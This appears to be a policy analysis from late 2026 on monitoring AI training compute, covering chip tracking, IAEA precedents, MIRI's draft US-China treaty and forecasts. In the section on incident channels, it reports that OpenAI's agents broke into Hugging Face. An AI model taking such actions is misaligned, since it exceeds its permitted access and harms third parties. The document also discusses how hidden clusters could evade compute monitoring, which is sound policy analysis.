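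Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors much wider access. In April 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to reveal its weapons programmes and let inspectors examine any site they chose. With the help of intelligence and a defector, the inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph a convoy carrying some of the enrichment equipment. These events made it hard to argue that checking only declared material was enough.

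The agency first used the authority it already had. In 1992, its governing board confirmed that it could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. North Korea refused one the following year, showing that the legal right to inspect did not guarantee access. The agency also developed environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory looks for microscopic traces of nuclear material. It can reveal secret work even after the equipment is gone.

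In May 1997, the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can visit many locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases when they are already at the site. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have, but the process was slow and some important countries stayed out. The American version took effect only in 2009 and lets the United States exclude activities that matter to its national security. Iran applied the protocol for some years and stopped in 2021.

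The Additional Protocol took six years to get from the discovery in Iraq to the model agreement, and almost eighteen years to take effect in the United States. Chip tracking took nineteen months to get from Cotton's bill to the negotiated defence text, an easier path because Congress could act without every other government's consent. The Chip Security Act is also much narrower than the Additional Protocol. Like the IAEA's checks before 1991, it would mostly confirm the location of things the authority already knows about.

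### Which conditions matter?

Six conditions seem to have helped in one or both cases. The table lists them with a judgement of how important each one is.

| Condition | Chip tracking | Nuclear inspection | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible failure | Smuggling and the Megaspeed allegations | Iraq's hidden programme | Helps, especially with intrusive rules |
| A method that works | Inspections, and signal timing for newer chips | Material accounts, then environmental sampling | Required |
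| A legislative vehicle | The annual defence bill | An existing treaty, then a new protocol | Legal authority is required, a must-pass bill only helps |
| Divided or weakened opposition | Nvidia lost ground between 2025 and 2026 | Iraq had lost a war, but other countries could refuse the protocol | Required where an opponent can block the rule |
| An agency with staff | Commerce, which may not have enough people | The IAEA, which already had inspectors | Required for enforcement |
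| A security motive | Competition with China | The spread of nuclear weapons | Helps |

Two cases can't prove that a condition is required, particularly when both made progress, so rules that failed or stalled are a useful check. The GAIN AI Act is the best comparison because the same company opposed it and it was included in the same kind of defence bill a year earlier.

The GAIN AI Act had a security motive and was part of a larger bill that the Senate passed by a wide margin. It failed because Nvidia and the White House opposed it while negotiators were settling the final text. By December 2026, Nvidia was in a weaker position. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so export controls threatened less of its expected income. Huang had resigned in November and then returned. The company was also requiring some foreign customers to use its tracking tool, so the industry could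 not easily claim that tracking was impossible. Some opponents remain, including the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) asked Congress to leave such measures out for the sake of the AI chip industry.

A rule can pass despite opposition, but only if whoever has the power to block it gives way, as Scott did on 3 December. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though a majority of the legislature supported it. Trump is the last person who can stop the chip measures on his own, and his White House helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, and the House passed its July version of the defence bill by just four votes.

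The Megaspeed case's influence is harder to judge, because the case was a visible failure and weakened Nvidia at the same time. The three bills had already passed a House committee and were on their way into the Senate's defence bill by July, before the controversy reached its height. Reports of smuggling had been accumulating for much longer. In March, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the controls, cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. The scandal probably brought the decision forward and made it politically damaging for any lawmaker to hold out, but chip tracking had a reasonable chance without it.

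The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 became law without a failure on the scale of Iraq's. Both rely mainly on developers' own reports, which companies accept more easily than inspectors. A visible failure seems to matter more for rules that let outsiders look for what someone wants to hide. But such a failure isn't enough on its own, since by early December Congress had passed no law in response to July's attack on Hugging Face.

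Republicans and Democrats who disagree about most AI regulation united behind the bill for security reasons. They want to keep chips away from China, so they had little reason to extend the rule to American data centres. Oversight of training at home would need a different motive, such as fear of what the models might do, and it would affect companies that these same lawmakers want to beat China in the AI race. The progress of chip tracking is therefore only weak evidence that Congress would accept domestic monitoring.

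Authorities can begin with a method that has known flaws. The IAEA improved its sampling after it began using its wider powers, and Commerce could start with newer chips and inspections before it has a reliable check for older ones. But they need a method that gives inspectors evidence to act on. Proposals that depend on chips recording their own training compute can't yet provide that evidence, because the hardware still needs years of work.

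Legal authority matters more than the type of bill that provides it. Commerce made its November rule without a new statute, and the IAEA widened some of its checks under existing agreements. But a statute has the advantage of lasting. President Trump could end Biden's reporting duty on his own, but he could not repeal the Chip Security Act that way. An administration could still weaken the Act by issuing generous waivers, accepting companies' own statements or missing deadlines.

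Adequate staffing is the least certain condition for chip tracking. FDD Action argued in March that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, couldn't keep up with smuggling on the scale the Financial Times had reported, which was partly why the group wanted location checks. Automated checks would save a lot of work but also create some. If the bureau monitored a million exported chips and 1% failed to respond in a given month, it would have 10,000 cases to explain, most of them presumably faults or repairs. Many would come from the same sites, so a small team could group them and follow up the worst, but it would need people in the right countries with permission to enter the buildings.

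Even if Congress passes the defence bill before the end of December, the first real sign of whether it has created a serious system would come in Commerce's report, due in July 2027 under the June timetable. Smugglers would face a real risk of being caught if the department planned to rely on signed location signals and unannounced visits. If it accepted annual statements from the chips' owners instead, the Chip Security Act would mostly add paperwork for law-abiding companies.

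## Could the United States and China monitor each other's training?

If both governments allowed it, American and Chinese inspectors could start counting chips in each other's largest data centres almost immediately. Verifying a ban on large training runs would be much harder, because inspectors would also have to rule out hidden clusters and tell training from ordinary use on machines that hold commercial and military secrets. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither step lets one country monitor the other's compute.

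### Which rules need a foreign counterpart

A reporting rule can work even if only one country adopts it. If California learned every month how much compute OpenAI used for research, Chinese developers would not gain any time from it. Publishing the figures would give Beijing information about American companies without the United States getting any in return, which is an argument for keeping the reports confidential. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making AI safer even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development.

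Limits are different, because a country that adopts them loses time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Downloadable models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests, which suggests that catching up would take slightly longer. Either way, an American limit that let China catch up within a year or so would probably lose its support in Congress long before then.

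Some people would want a limit on training whatever China did, because they fear that an American laboratory will lose control of its own model. Stopping that laboratory would reduce the risk, at least until a foreign one reached the same point. An agreement between the two countries would delay that longer, but Scher and colleagues think that without enforcement elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

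### Learning about compute without learning secrets

Each government would need to know how many AI chips the other country has, where they are, and whether their owners are using them as declared. It would also need some assurance that the other country has no undeclared chips.

Monitoring would expose sensitive information. An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets for bombing or sabotage. The logs that confirm a run's size can reveal how a developer trains its models, and some of the inspectors may be spies. American developers are ahead, so they have more to lose if their methods leak. China would have to account for the chips that smugglers brought in against American law.

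Some methods expose much less information than others. Limits on the links between chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, don't require inspectors to see any code. Power readings also reveal little, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that a verifier could classify jobs from power alone if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise them. The experiments of late 2026 are more encouraging, though none took place in a data centre run by a hostile government. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could record the readings that the host's own programs produce and compare later readings with them. Re-running part of a job gives the most detailed confirmation but also exposes the most information.

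Monitoring requires less new equipment if inspectors can stay at a site, watch the machines and read the logs. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the country being monitored. But if the equipment isn't ready, each side has to let in more people and show them more. A treaty signed in 2027 would be more intrusive than the same treaty signed in 2032, when better devices might do some of the inspectors' work.

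### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed draft agreement comes from Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the nonprofit MIRI. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and might face sanctions if they stayed out.

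The draft divides new training runs by size:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** the coalition bans the run.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** the developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** the developer needs no approval.

Owners of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register them, keep them in monitored facilities, and accept inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

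These limits are very low by current standards. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 940 times the threshold for the ban, and even DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much compute as the draft would permit. The draft would let people keep using existing models but would prohibit training new ones with as much compute as R1.

The cluster limit makes the ban hard to evade with a single unregistered cluster. At the speed Meta got from its H100s when it trained Llama 3, sixteen of them perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so such a cluster would take five years to reach 10^24. But it would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so small operators could often evade monitoring in the middle tier. Twenty such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, although slow connections between them would make this harder.

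To find unregistered chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of safe use.

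The draft also restricts research, because better methods make a fixed compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues finished the draft in late 2025. If methods have improved tenfold in the year since, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took 10^25 FLOP then, and 10^25 FLOP is 2.5 times the compute DeepSeek used for R1. The coalition would therefore forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. This looks like the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm with a few chips, and a government continuing the work in secret could choose a small and loyal team.

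### Would it work?

Writing in late 2025, Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it then. They add that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They describe the draft as an end goal and suggest reaching it in stages. They also accept that it would sacrifice useful AI and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and risk leaking secrets through inspections.

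The claim that monitoring is technically sufficient depends on how many chips a cheat could hide. To enforce the ban strictly, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 320 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Such a cluster is less than 0.1% of the chips that smugglers are estimated to have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to enforce. Reaching it in 90 days would take 320,000 H100s drawing about 400 megawatts, and intelligence agencies would be much more likely to notice a cluster of that size.

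A low limit leaves inspectors more room for mistakes. A hidden run of slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty, but it would use about a thousandth of Astra's compute and probably produce a much weaker model. Anyone cheating to overtake the frontier would have to hide far more than 320 chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities. Their treaty could plausibly delay superintelligence for some years even if inspectors missed a few small clusters. Its long-term prospects depend on the research ban, because each improvement in methods would let a hidden cluster train a stronger model.

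### Lighter agreements

The two governments could agree to something much less ambitious. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that they exchange technical practices instead of negotiating arms control, and only on problems they share, such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, a lesson the paper draws from a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva. Neither country would have to verify anything, because each could judge for itself whether the other's advice was useful.

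A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a more immediate danger. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise that its own models were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese bank, the US government could not have given an accurate explanation during those four days, and Chinese officials might have blamed an American intelligence agency. A channel would have helped only once OpenAI knew what had happened and told the US government. Such a channel therefore depends on companies monitoring their models and reporting incidents to their own governments, which intelligence agencies can check only imperfectly.

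As a third option, each government could notify the other of large training runs, for example those above 10^26 FLOP. Satellites could confirm that a declared site exists and is busy, and cloud companies' records could confirm the number of chip-hours if an auditor could see them. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. A false declaration would be risky, but the other side might not detect it, because a data centre serving customers can look much like one training a model.

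The US government is also badly placed to make such a promise. Since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, no federal rule has required American developers to report their training runs. Officials could ask for the figures, and most companies might provide them, but the government would have difficulty guaranteeing that its notifications were complete. China's government, with its state-owned cloud companies, would probably find this easier. A notification agreement would therefore first require a US reporting law.

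The table compares these options with stricter ones. The last column is a judgement based on the methods each would need.

| Agreement | What each side would learn | Main evidence | Could it start soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | How the other side tests and protects its models | None required | Yes |
| Incident channel | What the other government says about an incident | Reports from companies and victims | Yes |
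| Notification of large runs | The time and size of declared runs | Developers' reports, cloud records, satellites and intelligence | Yes, once domestic law requires reports |
| High limit, such as 10^27 FLOP | Whether the largest sites could exceed it | Inspections, chip records, power meters and whistleblowers | Roughly, with generous access |
| MIRI's ban | Whether almost any AI cluster is training a model, and what researchers are doing | Resident inspectors, chip tracking and checks on research | Only with extraordinary access |

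Notification would not satisfy a government that feared a secret programme, but it could establish which officials to call and how to define a training run. Settling those details would save time if the two countries later wanted a limit.

### What could be ready soon, and what needs years

Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) and Baker et al. (2025) largely agree that methods involving people are closer to ready than those involving new hardware. Inspections, whistleblower programmes and interviews are all close to ready, although the latter two would work less well in a country that punishes informants severely.

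Most of the remaining methods need years of research. One protective device for existing chips might take under two years to design and test, but mechanisms built into new chips would not be widespread before about 2032, even if companies started now. The longer governments discuss principles without anyone funding the work, the later these dates will be.

Scher and Thiergart also considered how one country could test another's models. Sealed areas inside chips might let both sides approve the test software without exposing the model or the questions. Simple versions looked close to ready, but existing chips might not withstand an attack by a state with large resources. The tests are another weak point, because researchers still can't reliably measure many important properties of a model.

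A more unusual suggestion is to train AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. Such training would be a poor basis for a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could train a model without the restriction.

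If governments wanted strict verification in the early 2030s, they would need to start other projects early, including data centres that both sides trust, full records of chips, and chips that can run a finished model but can't efficiently train one. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights, because a country that stole a powerful model could gain its abilities without a training run that inspectors could find. Each country also needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on agreements. Without them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, support from national leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

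### The talks of 2026

In May 2026, after Trump visited China, Beijing said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

In July, President Xi Jinping warned of a loss of control over AI and called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. His speech shows that official Chinese statements can endorse monitoring, but he did not offer to admit foreign inspectors. MIRI included the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements selected to support its case for cooperation. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) instead treats China's AI diplomacy as a threat to America's position. Beijing could be sincerely worried about AI and also hope that international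 rules would help it catch up.

Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next summit. After three days of meetings in Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

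*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that are almost identical in substance. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Neither quoted passage mentions training runs or compute. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give.

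Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

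The most specific claim came the next day from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen adds that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a written version would cover military use of AI and would not require either country to disclose how it trains its models.

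Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

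The promise of independent checks could be a starting point for audited reporting, in which each country appoints its own auditors and shares only a summary of their findings. This would be less intrusive than admitting foreign inspectors, but it would give a suspicious rival much less assurance. The compact is still a proposal, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that Washington would resist strong common rules. The two countries could agree much more easily on general language about human control than on checks with a defined scope and deadline.

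### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

The chip measures in the US defence bill might help a future agreement by giving Washington something to trade for inspections, or they might hinder it by leading China to hide more of its compute and rely on chips that the United States can't track.

China has good reason to want better access to advanced chips, because its developers have much less computing capacity than their American rivals and rent large amounts of it abroad. The United States could offer some chips in return for reliable records of where they are and how Chinese companies use them. Export controls can also simplify verification because, as Scher and Thiergart note, fewer governments have to cooperate when compute is concentrated in fewer countries. They add that strong controls and good protection of model weights might make an agreement unnecessary in the short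 term, because the United States could regulate frontier development at home without worrying about foreign competitors. That seems optimistic, since China is currently a few months behind the leaders.

Beijing rejects the controls. In July, after reports that the Senate would add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang accused the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and called on it to stop politicising trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators also predict that further restrictions will make the country's companies more self-sufficient.

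Some evidence supports that prediction. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If he is right on both points, switching to domestic chips hurts China now but would gradually weaken American leverage. It would also make verification harder, since Nvidia's sales records don't cover Huawei's chips.

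The controls do not seem to have stopped the two governments from talking. Xi visited Washington two months after the dispute over the chip bills, and met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and remote access. But a summit requires much less cooperation than opening a data centre to inspectors, so this is only weak evidence that inspections could continue through the same disputes.

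Countries use verification when they don't trust each other, so the worry about trust is partly misplaced. Export controls are a more serious problem, because they give China a reason to conceal chips even if it intends to obey a training limit. An honest declaration would reveal which banned chips Chinese companies had obtained and might help American prosecutors identify the smugglers. If China left those chips out, inspectors could not tell whether a company was hiding a past purchase or preparing a secret training run. To deal with this, an agreement could include an amnesty for chips declared before a certain date, although American lawmakers might see that as a reward for smuggling.

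Leverage also depends on the United States being willing to relax its chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the talks. That might protect a modest technical exchange, but it would give up the most obvious thing to trade for inspections. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit what the president could offer. If it became law at the end of December 2026 in its current form, the Commerce Department could not raise the performance limit for chip sales to China until mid-2028. American negotiators could still discuss weaker chips, but they would need Congress's help to offer China the Blackwell chips it can't currently buy.

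## How likely is serious monitoring, and how soon?

Audited reporting of large training runs could begin in the United States in January 2028, but it will probably take longer. There is about a 25% chance that a country with frontier developers will require and enforce audited reporting by the end of 2029. A US law that makes developers report their compute without an audit is roughly twice as likely, and a verified limit agreed between the United States and China is very unlikely by then. These figures are judgements. None of the forecasts discussed below covers audited compute reporting, so they can only help with related questions.

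### Forecasts of reporting and safety checks

In spring 2023, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 professional forecasters and AI experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. The median forecast was a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed this requirement later that year, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The forecasters underestimated how quickly a president could act but were right to doubt that the United States would have a lasting rule.

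Later forecasts mostly concern safety checks. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require these checks before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By November, they had lowered it to 25% (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025).

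On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price in April 2026 implied an 82% chance of testing and evaluation requirements for frontier models by 2028. That is more than three times the Metaculus figure for what sounds like nearly the same event. The traders may have expected weaker rules to count, or the market may have had too few traders for its price to be reliable. Prices in small markets can be badly wrong. In December 2025, the four traders in Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* put the chance of a national law with safety requirements at 69% before 2029 and 66% before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a law that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

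A larger market, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, is on whether the federal government will impose a new safety requirement on AI companies during 2026. It stood at 26% in May 2026. With three weeks left in the year, a new requirement looks unlikely. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this year's executive order as a framework for companies to work with the government, which doesn't sound like a requirement. The White House's deadline for hiring auditors sounds more like one, but its legal basis is unclear.

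Testing a finished model would be enough for any of these questions about safety checks to resolve "yes", even if nobody checked the developer's compute figure against its logs. A high market price on a question about testing requirements is therefore weak evidence that audited compute reporting is coming.

### Forecasts of verification, caps and treaties

The 2023 workshop's forecast was a 7% chance that by 2028 the United States would enforce updates to chips' firmware (their built-in software) to track how the chips are used. *Can hardware save us from software*, an essay from early 2026, is more optimistic about simpler measures, with about a 50% chance that the United States will require location checks on exported chips before 2028 and a 25% chance that the EU will require some kind of verification mechanism in chips before 2029. The essay acknowledges that these numbers rest largely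 on intuition. In May 2026, the three traders in Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* gave the same two events chances of 34% and 24%.

Given the chip-tracking measure in the defence bill, a 50% chance of some kind of check on exported chips looks too low. But the June version of the measure would let the Commerce Department accept inspections or trusted companies' statements instead of location signals, so the forecast could still turn out wrong even if Congress passes it.

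Licensing chips would be closer to monitoring than checking their location is. In 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown of large compute* gave a 40% chance that the United States would track and license advanced chips in large clusters by 2028. That looks high, since the licensing bill Representative Foster wants is still only planned for next year.

The workshop forecast a 15% chance of caps on compute by 2027. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 39.9% chance of US restrictions on compute capacity before 2050. If that chance were the same every year, it would be about 2% a year, or 7% by the end of 2029. The constant rate is a simplification, and anyone who expects dangerous AI soon would put more of the probability in the next few years.

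Forecasts of international agreements vary with the wording:

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty requiring the US and China to be open about large training runs, by 2030 | Spring 2023 | 16% |
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2030 | December 2024 | 35% |
| International pause on large runs in effect on 1 January 2028 | February 2025 | 5% |
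| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2030 | July 2025 | 19% |
| The same treaty question | August 2025 | 16% |
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier development, by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 23% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI, before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% |

The first row comes from the workshop and the last from Metaculus. The December 2024 figure is from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, and the two later treaty figures are from its *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Forecasting AI Futures*. A government can sign a treaty without becoming party to it, which explains some of the fall from 35% to 19% but probably not all of it.

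The 5% for a pause was a price listed in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. The 23% comes from nine traders in Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which has strict criteria: either all the major powers must adopt a binding halt, or some must adopt one and commit to enforcing it against the rest. The moratorium question allows six more years than the pause question, so the two prices don't contradict each other.

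Published scenarios are sometimes mistaken for forecasts. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, for example, works out what would happen to investments if an international agency enforced drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. An investor can find this analysis useful without thinking such a pause is likely.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters who expected little from governments have usually been right. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* resolved No because no US rule limiting large training runs existed by January 2025. A Metaculus question on whether the United States would restrict compute before 2026 also resolved No. *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) resolved No as well, after a final forecast of 1%.

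Metaculus and Manifold both hosted the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, which makes their forecasts comparable. The Metaculus version (2023) stood at 10% in October 2024, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and at 0.1% a year later. The Manifold version, with about 20 traders, was still at 21% in June 2025. Neither the United States nor California introduced such a licence. Prices in small play-money markets seem to be too high on questions like this, perhaps because traders gain little from correcting a price when the payout is months away.

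Other forecasts failed because the rule they depended on was revoked. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 90% chance that the US government would judge some model to have passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus later annulled the question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024). The forecasters were probably right that models would pass this threshold, since Epoch's estimates now put GPT-6 Astra far above it. But after Trump revoked Biden's order, developers no longer had to report their training compute to the government.

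Vague wording can also make a forecast hard to score. In June 2026, a real-money market gave a 13% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Taken literally, that wording could cover OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August, even though the company moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

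All of these market prices predate July's attack on Hugging Face. The 2023 workshop offers a rough way to adjust for such an event. Its participants gave US compute restrictions a 10% chance by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. They defined that loosely, as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The break-ins may qualify. In terms of odds:

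0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.11 without a catastrophe

0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43 with one

The odds rise almost fourfold, and the same increase would take Metaculus's 25% forecast for federal safety checks to about 56%. That is probably too high, because forecasters who said 25% had already allowed for some chance of an incident. By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response to the attack.

### Why it might come within a few years

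Legislators have moved faster in the past year than the old forecasts implied. Since December 2025, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 has taken effect, and the European Commission has gained its enforcement powers. Chip tracking has reached the final text of the defence bill. California's attorney general is a sponsor of SB 27, the state bill that includes verified compute reports. So far, though, legislators have agreed mainly on safety plans and incident reports.

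Voters in both parties want more than that. In a September poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked what US companies should do, 47% said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar preference for slowing development without stopping it.

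*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults for the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In late September, 64% of respondents and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Respondents trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to regulate AI, which suits an audit law better than a licensing agency.

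Public support is a weaker predictor than it appears from these numbers. None of the published findings concerns compute, and people can favour a safety standard in a survey without changing their vote over it. Navigator Research found that AI still ranked behind issues such as inflation. Political scientists also disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. A 2023 forecast from Bristol AI Safety Centre cites a well-known study of 1,779 policy issues, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect after controlling for the wishes of economic elites and business groups, though reanalyses have challenged that finding. On AI, both parties' voters and some of the industry lean the same way, so politicians would not have to choose between voters and industry on every issue.

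The White House wants frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and Prime Minister Burnham wants an international compact that includes independent checks. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. Audits would not slow developers much, so he could accept them while still resisting a slowdown.

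### Why it might not

The United States has three times come close to monitoring training runs and then backed away: with Biden's reporting requirement, customer checks by cloud companies, and California's SB 1047. The state laws that passed do not require audited compute figures.

Federal politicians could also override state laws. Trump has signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the administration has set up a task force to challenge them in court. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* names California's frontier transparency law as a possible early target and notes that Congress could settle the dispute with a statute that expressly overrides state laws. Such a statute might replace California's law with something just as good, but if it were weak, it would remove the law's requirements without replacing them.

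The Great American AI Act shows how hard it is to assemble a majority in Congress. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. The SAFE AI Act and its rivals have since given legislators stronger alternatives but also divided supporters of regulation among several bills.

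Industry money matters most when a bill is close to passing, as the GAIN AI Act was when Nvidia lobbied against it. Compute reporting would affect more companies than that bill did, and richer ones, including the cloud providers that would have to hand over records. But OpenAI supports some form of public tracking, and a compute audit threatens a company's income much less than losing a large export market does. Developers therefore seem more likely to press for narrow definitions and long deadlines than to fight every form of reporting. A law weakened this way could pass and still fall short of serious implementation.

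### How long each kind of monitoring takes

Rules that use existing records can start years before rules that need new chips. *Can hardware save us from software* estimates that tamper-proof mechanisms would take three to seven years to develop, with substantial funding and chipmakers' cooperation. Replacing the capacity of major data centres would take another three to five years. Devices that only reveal tampering, fitted to existing servers and combined with inspections, could be ready in three to eight years in total. The essay adds about a year to each estimate for governments to draft a policy.

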